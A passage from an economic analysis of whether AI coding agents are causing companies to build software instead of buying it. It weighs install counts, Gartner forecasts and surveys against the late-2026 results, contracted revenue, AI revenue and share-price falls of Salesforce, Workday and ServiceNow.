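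Third, the accounts do not track cancelled seats. They would miss an early loss of customers if other customers were paying more.

More recent evidence comes from Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, which publishes installation counts from users who agree to share them. Installations of Postman, which developers use to test connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in the year to October 2026. Over the same period, installations of Notion, a program for notes and projects, rose from 6,140 to 60,782. Installations of AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to Notion, reached only 2.4% of Notion's figure.

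Bruno, an open-source alternative to Postman, did much better, growing from almost nothing to 75,820 installations. That is more than half of Postman's total, which also kept growing. But Bruno is older than ChatGPT, so coding agents did not create it. The counts are also weak evidence about revenue, since an installation is not a paid seat, and some of the growth may come from more people using Homebrew.

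Gartner's forecast for worldwide software spending in 2026 changed little after the sell-off. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) expected spending to grow 15.2%. In July 2026, Gartner (2026) expected it to grow 15.5%, to $1.468 trillion. Gartner bases these forecasts largely on the sales of more than a thousand vendors, so they leave out tools that companies build themselves but should reflect a large fall in purchases.

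Total spending can still rise while vendors lose seats. John-David Lovelock of Gartner said in late 2025 that AI features were everywhere in the software that companies already owned, and that "these features cost more money" (Gartner, 2025). If a customer cuts 10% of its seats and the price of each remaining seat rises by 25%, its bill rises by 12.5%.

The total also doesn't show where the money goes. Gartner forecasts 14.6% growth in 2027. *What Gartner's 2027 software forecast means for buyers* (Owen, 2026) cites an analysis by SaaStr, a site about the software business, that attributes a meaningful share of that growth to higher prices for the same seats, along with AI add-ons and usage charges. Gartner's total also includes AI models, on which it expects spending to grow by 117%. A company that cancelled some of its Salesforce seats and spent the savings on AI models would leave the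 total unchanged.

Gartner's figures are good evidence that companies have not stopped buying software in general, but much weaker evidence about any one vendor. Lovelock warned that the growth was "not a rising tide lifts all boats market trend."

### Purchases that companies decided against

The most direct evidence that organisations are building software instead of buying it comes from McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Of those asked, 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could make its own version with coding agents.

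Only people whose organisations regularly used AI answered this question. They made up nearly nine in ten of the sample, so if the other organisations had built nothing this way, the share of all respondents would be about 28%.

The wording covers different kinds of decisions. A bank that skipped a $20-a-month status tracker counts the same as one that abandoned a $10 million contract. So does an organisation that turned down an add-on from its current vendor, or one that might not have bought the product anyway. Tinkoff and colleagues did not measure how much the organisations would have spent, whether the replacements worked, or whether anyone still used them.

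Answers varied by industry:

| Industry | Share that decided against a purchase | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| technology | 41% | 199 |
| healthcare providers and payers | 39% | 47 |
| financial institutions | 36% | 148 |
| consumer goods and retail | 29% | 116 |
| insurance | 19% | 40 |
| public and social sector | 17% | 71 |

Technology companies have the most programmers, so their lead fits Klotz's point about skill. With 47 respondents, the healthcare result could easily be 14 points too high or too low, so it is weak evidence against his advice to buy regulated software. Klotz also sorts applications rather than industries, so a hospital could follow his advice by buying its patient-records system and building its own staff rota software.

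Companies that get the most from AI build their own software more often. Tinkoff and colleagues call respondents high performers if they attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly half of these respondents reported forgoing a purchase, against 31% of the others. If other companies learn to use AI as effectively, more of them may start building. But only 92 respondents were high performers, and organisations that were already good at software may be better at both using AI and building their own tools.

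In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 18.6% of the 13,338 people who built software for their own organisations said they were replacing paid vendors, a smaller figure than McKinsey's. Most wrote small scripts (77.3%) or internal tools for their team (63.0%). The two results are compatible because McKinsey counted organisations that had skipped even one purchase, while most of what programmers build in-house may be software that nobody sells.

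Malo and colleagues describe one company's choice in more detail. Lucid's product team looked at commercial tools for researching customer accounts, then built its own tool, Archie, using the team's data. In its published account, the team mentions usage costs, code review, security work and doubts about who would maintain the tool. These are largely the costs that stay high in the expense-claims example.

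Other surveys point towards building, but their sponsors often have something to sell:

- Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* reports that 35% of 817 customers and builders had replaced at least one SaaS tool, and that 78% expected to build more in 2026. Retool sells tools for building internal software and recruited people who already do so.
- CIO&Leader's *85% of surveyed US IT Executives expect IT budgets to rise* covers a survey of more than 200 American executives before 2026, in which 55% planned to replace commercial software with AI-generated applications. Recognize, which ran the survey, invests in technology services. A plan is also much easier to make than a working replacement.
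- The Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) found that 56.0% of 830 technology decision-makers preferred to build most of their applications. Half a year earlier it had been 56.6%.

The Futurum figure is weak evidence of what buyers do, because it records only a stated preference. More than half of these decision-makers said they preferred to build software, although only about 13% of American software investment goes to in-house work. The samples differ, but the gap is very large. The figure also dates from January 2026, so it cannot show any effect of the models released in February.

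### Seats and budgets

Vendors could also lose seats if their customers cut jobs, but the McKinsey survey is more reassuring about that. Only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped to reduce their total workforce in the past year, and two-thirds reported little or no change. A year earlier, 32% had expected a reduction.

The share of respondents predicting a fall in employment over the next year has risen again, to 39%. If they are overestimating by the same proportion as last time, about 17% will see one (39% × 14 ÷ 32). Total employment is only a rough guide to the number of software seats, because a factory can cut workers who never had an account.

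In the Recognize survey, 85% of the executives expected a larger technology budget for 2026. More of that money was going to AI, which competes with other software for funds. The venture-capital firm Mayfield found in its 2026 survey of technology executives that 56% were moving money from established vendors to startups built around AI. Mayfield invests in such startups, so it has an interest in the result. Switching to a startup hurts the old vendor as much as building a replacement in-house would, but it does not mean that customers are making their own software.

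The cost of AI may also slow building. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* (2026) reports that 93% of respondents in another of the firm's surveys had exceeded their AI budgets. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, about one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. High performers, the companies that build most readily, were about three times as likely as others to report that costs had limited their use of coding agents.

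None of these figures measures cancelled seats or lost renewals. A study of those would have to follow the same customers over several years and record what software each one built, how much it cost to keep running, and what the customer then stopped buying. Malo and colleagues suggest repeating the survey of programmers by 2028 to see whether the share replacing paid vendors has risen above 18.6%. They argue that by 2031 the vendors most exposed to this competition should show declines in seats, prices or revenue relative to less exposed ones. If agents keep improving and none of this happens, customers must have been paying mostly for something other than the code.

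## Software companies' results since February 2026

By early December 2026, Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow had published results for a quarter ending in September or October, and all three were still growing. But at Salesforce and Workday, the money customers had committed to pay in later years was growing much more slowly than revenue, and many customers were still on contracts signed before the new models came out.

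The three companies sell programs that customers' staff log in to, so their financial results can show whether customers are buying fewer seats or replacing the software, as feared. Those results are a poor guide to FactSet, S&P Global and Thomson Reuters, which sell data and research and face a different risk.

### Why the damage would appear slowly

Business software contracts often run for several years, and customers usually can't reduce their number of seats until the contract ends. Suppose a vendor earns $100 million a year from three-year contracts whose end dates are spread evenly, and from 5 February 2026 every customer whose contract ends renews with 20% fewer seats.

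By the end of October, nearly nine months later, about a quarter of the contracts have ended, and the vendor's annual income has dropped by $5 million (25% × 20% × $100 million). The loss reaches the full $20 million only in February 2029. If the vendor would otherwise have grown by 10% in a year, it can still report growth of about 5%, and an outsider may see only a mild slowdown.

By the end of October, about three-quarters of a renewal cycle had passed on one-year contracts and a quarter on three-year contracts. No vendor with contracts of a year or more has been through a full cycle since the releases.

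Contracted future revenue can fall before reported revenue does. It is the money customers have committed to pay for service the vendor has not yet delivered, and companies call it backlog or remaining performance obligations. They report one figure for the next 12 months and another for the full remaining contract terms. At the end of October, Workday's total equalled about 2.8 years of its subscription revenue, and Salesforce's about 1.4 years of its revenue. ServiceNow's equalled about 1.9 years of its subscription revenue at the end of September. Workday could therefore lose a lot of future business before its revenue fell.

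### Growth before and after February

Salesforce last reported results before the sell-off on 3 December 2025 (Salesforce, 2025), and Workday did so in late November. Both reports covered quarters ending that October. *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese summary of Salesforce's filing, gives the company's figures for the same quarter a year later, and *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat* (Riley, 2026) gives Workday's. ServiceNow's figures are in *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (金融界, 2026), which includes a machine-translated transcript of the company's call with analysts.

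| Growth on a year earlier | Salesforce, Oct 2025 | Salesforce, Oct 2026 | Workday, Oct 2025 | Workday, Oct 2026 | ServiceNow, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subscription revenue | 10% | 14% | 15% | 12.8% | 21% |
| contracted for the next 12 months | 11% | 14% | 17.6% | 12.3% | 20.5% |
| all contracted revenue | 12% | 10% | 17.0% | 6.1% | 22% |

Salesforce's faster revenue growth came from acquisitions. Its total revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion, of which $470 million came from Informatica, a data-management company it had acquired, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue grew by just under 9%, about the same as a year earlier. Growth excluding both acquisitions may have been slightly lower, because Salesforce also completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer-service startup, during the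 quarter.

The 12-month figure needs the same correction. In December 2025 Salesforce expected Informatica to add about four percentage points to its growth, according to a summary by the financial-data site Alpha Spread. If it still added four points in October 2026, the 14% in the table would be about 10% without Informatica. Salesforce forecast 9% for the following quarter, when both years' figures include Informatica. Growth would then have slowed gently, from 11% to about 10% and then 9%.

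Workday's growth slowed more. It forecasts 10% growth in subscription revenue for the current quarter, down from 15% a year before. Acquisitions make this comparison less exact too, since the October 2025 contract figures already included Paradox, which Workday had just bought. Growth at large software companies had also been slowing before 2026, so agents are only one possible reason.

The weakest numbers are for the more distant future. Subtracting the 12-month figure from the total leaves what customers have committed to pay after the next year:

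- Salesforce: from $30.1 billion to $31.7 billion, up 5%
- Workday: from $17.8 billion to $18.3 billion, up 3%

One would expect to see this first if customers were becoming unsure how many seats they would need. It could also happen because fewer large multi-year contracts came up for renewal this year, leaving the existing ones to run down. Ehsan (2026), in *Workday's AI Sales Tripled and Workday Stock Still Fell 7%*, took the gap at Workday as a sign that multi-year commitments were building up more slowly.

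ServiceNow is an exception. The same subtraction gives growth of about 23%, faster than its revenue grew. It too had bought companies, but its customers were clearly still willing to sign contracts for years ahead. One reason may be that it sells software for managing, monitoring and securing AI agents. Its finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, told analysts that every new agent a customer adds needs all three.

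### Early renewals

ServiceNow and Workday said that customers had renewed early and that this would make growth in contracted revenue look slower in the next quarter.

For example, a customer might pay $1.2 million a year under a contract ending on 30 November. On 30 September the vendor can count only the remaining two months, or $200,000, as contracted for the next 12 months. If the customer renews in September, the vendor counts the full $1.2 million. By 31 December it counts $1.2 million whether the customer renewed early or on time.

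An early renewal therefore raises the September figure and leaves December's unchanged. Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*, reported that ServiceNow expected growth in its 12-month figure to slow from 21%, adjusted for exchange rates, to 18.5%. The 18.5% is probably the better guide to how the business is doing. Likewise, Workday's forecast of 10% to 11% is a better guide than the 12.3% it reported for October.

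ServiceNow's outlook also included a forecast of $4.245 billion in subscription revenue. Moadel gives about $4.25 billion as the company's revenue forecast, below the $4.36 billion analysts expected. Adding the $118 million ServiceNow earned from professional services in the previous quarter brings the total to $4.36 billion, so the shortfall seems to come from comparing subscription revenue with total revenue.

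Early renewal is some evidence that a customer does not expect to need far fewer seats within a year, because signing early would then be unwise unless the vendor offered a good discount.

### Retention and seats

ServiceNow renewed 98% of the business that came up for renewal in the third quarter of 2026, which rules out a rush to cancel among its customers. Zacks' *Workday Q3 Earnings Beat on Strength in Subscription Services* (2025) reported 97% retention at Workday before the sell-off. These rates are less informative about the number of seats customers keep, because a customer that renews with 800 seats instead of 1,000 may still count as having renewed, depending on how the company calculates the rate.

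On 2 December, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called his customers' seats "durable", according to Wheatley (2026) in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. A count of seats would be much better evidence than his description.

Benioff also said Salesforce had lengthened its contracts in every segment, and ServiceNow reported that its average contract was still getting longer. Customers may be signing for longer because they are confident they will keep needing the software. Vendors also have a motive to tie customers in before agents improve, and may be offering discounts to do it. Either way, customers with longer contracts must wait longer before they can cut seats. Benioff's claim is hard to reconcile with the 5% growth in Salesforce's commitments beyond the next year, because longer contracts should have raised those faster than anything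 else. The change may be too recent to have had much effect.

Workday, whose contracts depend on how many people its customers employ, announced in September that it would cut about 2.5% of its own workforce, mostly in product and technology. Gerrit Kazmaier, its president of product and technology, said in November, "I don't think we necessarily need more heads." Ehsan concluded that Workday's customers could decide the same about their own staff.

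### What agents earn for the vendors

Vendors began changing their pricing before February. In December 2025, Futurum Research's *Salesforce Q3 FY 2026* (2025) discussed Salesforce's company-wide licence agreements for agents. ServiceNow has since moved furthest towards charging by use. In October, its chief executive, Bill McDermott, described a mixed model in which customers choose how they pay and a growing part of the bill depends on consumption. One new product, a help desk called Flow, charges by use instead of by seat, and customers can sign up and start using it the same day.

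The companies now report sizeable sums from AI, though each counts something different:

| Company | What it counts | Earlier | Latest | Latest as a share of annual subscription revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | yearly revenue from Agentforce and Data 360 | $1.4 billion | about $3.9 billion | about 9% |
| Workday | yearly revenue from AI products | about $325 million | more than $750 million | about 7% |
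| ServiceNow | yearly value of AI contracts, target for end of 2026 | $1 billion | $1.7 billion | about 11% |

The earlier figures for Salesforce and Workday are from a year before. The one for ServiceNow, which raised its target twice, is from the start of 2026. Workday's earlier figure is calculated from its reported growth of more than 130%.

Salesforce's $3.9 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), is the least useful of the three figures for judging agents because it includes Data 360, which brings a customer's data together in one place. In December 2025, Agentforce accounted for only $540 million of the $1.4 billion total. Some of the increase since then may also have come from Informatica, which sells data software. EconoTimes also reports that Salesforce's agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter,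 up from 4 billion in an earlier period, but extra tasks bring in no extra money from customers who pay a fixed price for unlimited use.

Workday's figures show how much AI products can do for a vendor whose older business is slowing. Its subscription revenue was running at about $10.1 billion a year in October 2026, up from $9.0 billion. Taking the AI products out of both years:

- October 2025: $8.98 billion − $0.33 billion = $8.65 billion
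- October 2026: $10.13 billion − $0.75 billion = $9.38 billion
- growth without AI products: about 8%

AI products therefore supplied more than a third of Workday's growth. This estimate is rough, because recurring revenue at the end of a quarter is not quite the same as revenue earned during it, and some of the AI revenue may have come from companies Workday bought. Customers may also have spent money on AI products that they would otherwise have spent on other Workday products.

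About 30% of Workday's customers now license at least one AI product, up from 12% a year earlier. The company can still sell to the other 70%, but it will need to keep doing so quickly. Workday's target for next year is total growth of 11%. If growth in the rest of the business slows no further than its current 8%, AI revenue will have to rise by nearly half to meet that target.

By October, selling more AI features had not reduced profit margins at Salesforce or Workday, even though each use costs the vendor money. Salesforce's operating margin rose from 21.3% to 22.8%, and Workday's adjusted margin rose from 28.5% to 31.4%. However, Salesforce's free cash flow fell by a third, to $1.5 billion. ServiceNow's net income fell by about 45%, although its adjusted profit, which leaves out some large costs, rose by about 5%.

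### Software that works through Claude and ChatGPT

In February, investors worried that workers would stop opening Salesforce and give their instructions to Claude or ChatGPT instead. All three vendors have since helped make that possible.

Salesforce introduced Claudeforce with Anthropic in August and ChatGPTforce on 2 December. With ChatGPTforce, a salesperson can plan a client meeting or update a sales record by talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's agents can connect to the same data. Salesforce has a similar arrangement with Microsoft for Copilot. In October, ServiceNow announced a ChatGPT plugin as part of a wider agreement with OpenAI, and Workday and Anthropic agreed to connect Claude with Workday's agents and its staff and finance data.

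The vendors still do the work that depends on their records. Desiree Motamedi of Salesforce told reporters that a customer's existing permissions, workflows and controls still apply when someone works through ChatGPT. ServiceNow describes a similar arrangement with Google, in which Gemini handles the conversation and ServiceNow carries out the task under the customer's rules.

The vendors are also trying to keep users in their own interfaces. Workday paid about $1.1 billion for Sana, an AI interface, and made it the start page for users in October. If this works, Workday will depend less on Claude to bring customers to its software. Workday still agreed to connect its software to Claude, presumably because customers who already use Claude would have asked for it.

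The AI revenue figures in the table do not show income from these partnerships separately, so it is too early to say whether vendors earn more or less from customers who work through ChatGPT.

### Where the AI companies' money came from

Anthropic and OpenAI grew much faster than any of these vendors. Peterson's calculations of what would justify the two companies' valuations imply their sales in spring 2026:

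- Anthropic: $1.47 trillion ÷ 1.41¹⁰ = about $47 billion a year
- OpenAI: $1.32 trillion ÷ 1.49¹⁰ = about $25 billion a year

That $72 billion includes revenue that did not come at software vendors' expense. Consumers pay for ChatGPT, and companies pay for coding agents partly with money they would have spent on programmers. Some of the money also passes through the vendors. If a customer pays Salesforce $100 for an agent that runs on Claude, and Salesforce pays Anthropic $30 for the model, the two companies report $130 of revenue between them. Anthropic's $30 results from Salesforce's sale and does not reduce Salesforce's revenue.

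The vendors' slowdown is also tiny compared with the AI companies' sales. Workday would have earned about $50 million more in the quarter to October if its subscriptions had kept growing at 15%, and Salesforce about $20 million more if it had grown by a full 9% without Informatica. Together that is under $300 million a year, less than half of 1% of the AI companies' sales in the spring. Agents may not have caused any of it.

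These are only two vendors, and a larger loss would show up when contracts end, which most have not. Agents may also have done harm even though revenue rose, since a vendor might have grown faster without them. Still, the comparison rules out the idea that the AI companies' growth had already come mainly from vendors like these.

### Share prices in late 2026

ServiceNow's shares had recovered strongly by autumn and then lost most of the gain in a day. On 10 February the business was worth $105 billion, including debt. Dividing its latest adjusted profit by its adjusted earnings per share gives about 1.04 billion shares, which makes the later values easy to estimate:

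| Date | Share price | Approximate value | Multiple of the cash flow forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | | $105 billion | 18 |
| 28 October | $150.13 | $156 billion | 27 |
| 29 October | $109.67 | $114 billion | 20 |

The multiples use the $5.8 billion of free cash flow that analysts predicted in February, so they show changes in value, not in the forecast. The October values leave out debt, so they are slightly low by comparison. The October prices come from AiSeek's *ServiceNow shares fell 26.95% after Q3 report; Pomerantz opened investor investigation* (2026), an automated summary of a law firm's press release, but they are consistent with the 19% fall to $122 that Moadel reported during the morning.

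The 27% loss in one day was far larger than the 7.6% ServiceNow lost on 5 February, and it came after a quarter in which revenue beat forecasts and the company raised its AI target. A vendor's own forecast set off the selling, which was concentrated in software. That morning Salesforce was down 6%, Workday 5% and the iShares software fund 5%, while a fund that follows the S&P 500 was down only 0.5%.

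Investors reacted similarly to the other two companies' results. Workday's shares closed at $179.23 on 24 November, already below their price of $193 on the morning ServiceNow's shares fell, and then lost 7% in late trading after its results. Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% in late trading on 2 December. Both companies had beaten forecasts for revenue and earnings and expected growth to slow.

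At its November close, Workday traded at about 16 times its adjusted earnings, based on the latest quarter's $2.82 a share, annualized. ServiceNow, which was growing faster, still traded at about 27 times after its fall.

Partnerships with AI companies no longer seemed to lift software shares. The shares had jumped in February when Anthropic announced plugins that worked with existing products. ServiceNow announced its wider agreement with OpenAI alongside the results that sent its shares down by a quarter, and Salesforce launched ChatGPTforce on the day its shares fell.

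Fear of agents probably contributed to the autumn falls in share prices, because it gives investors a reason to expect slower growth to last. Moadel reported that analysts doubted whether ServiceNow's AI deals would turn into subscription revenue. But the companies also had ordinary problems. ServiceNow missed its earnings forecast and blamed the cost of acquisitions. Salesforce's cash flow was almost $500 million below what analysts expected, it forecast a $50 million loss from exchange rates, and it had just agreed to buy two more companies for about $8.3 billion in total. A shareholder could have sold for any of these reasons without believing that an agent would replace the software.
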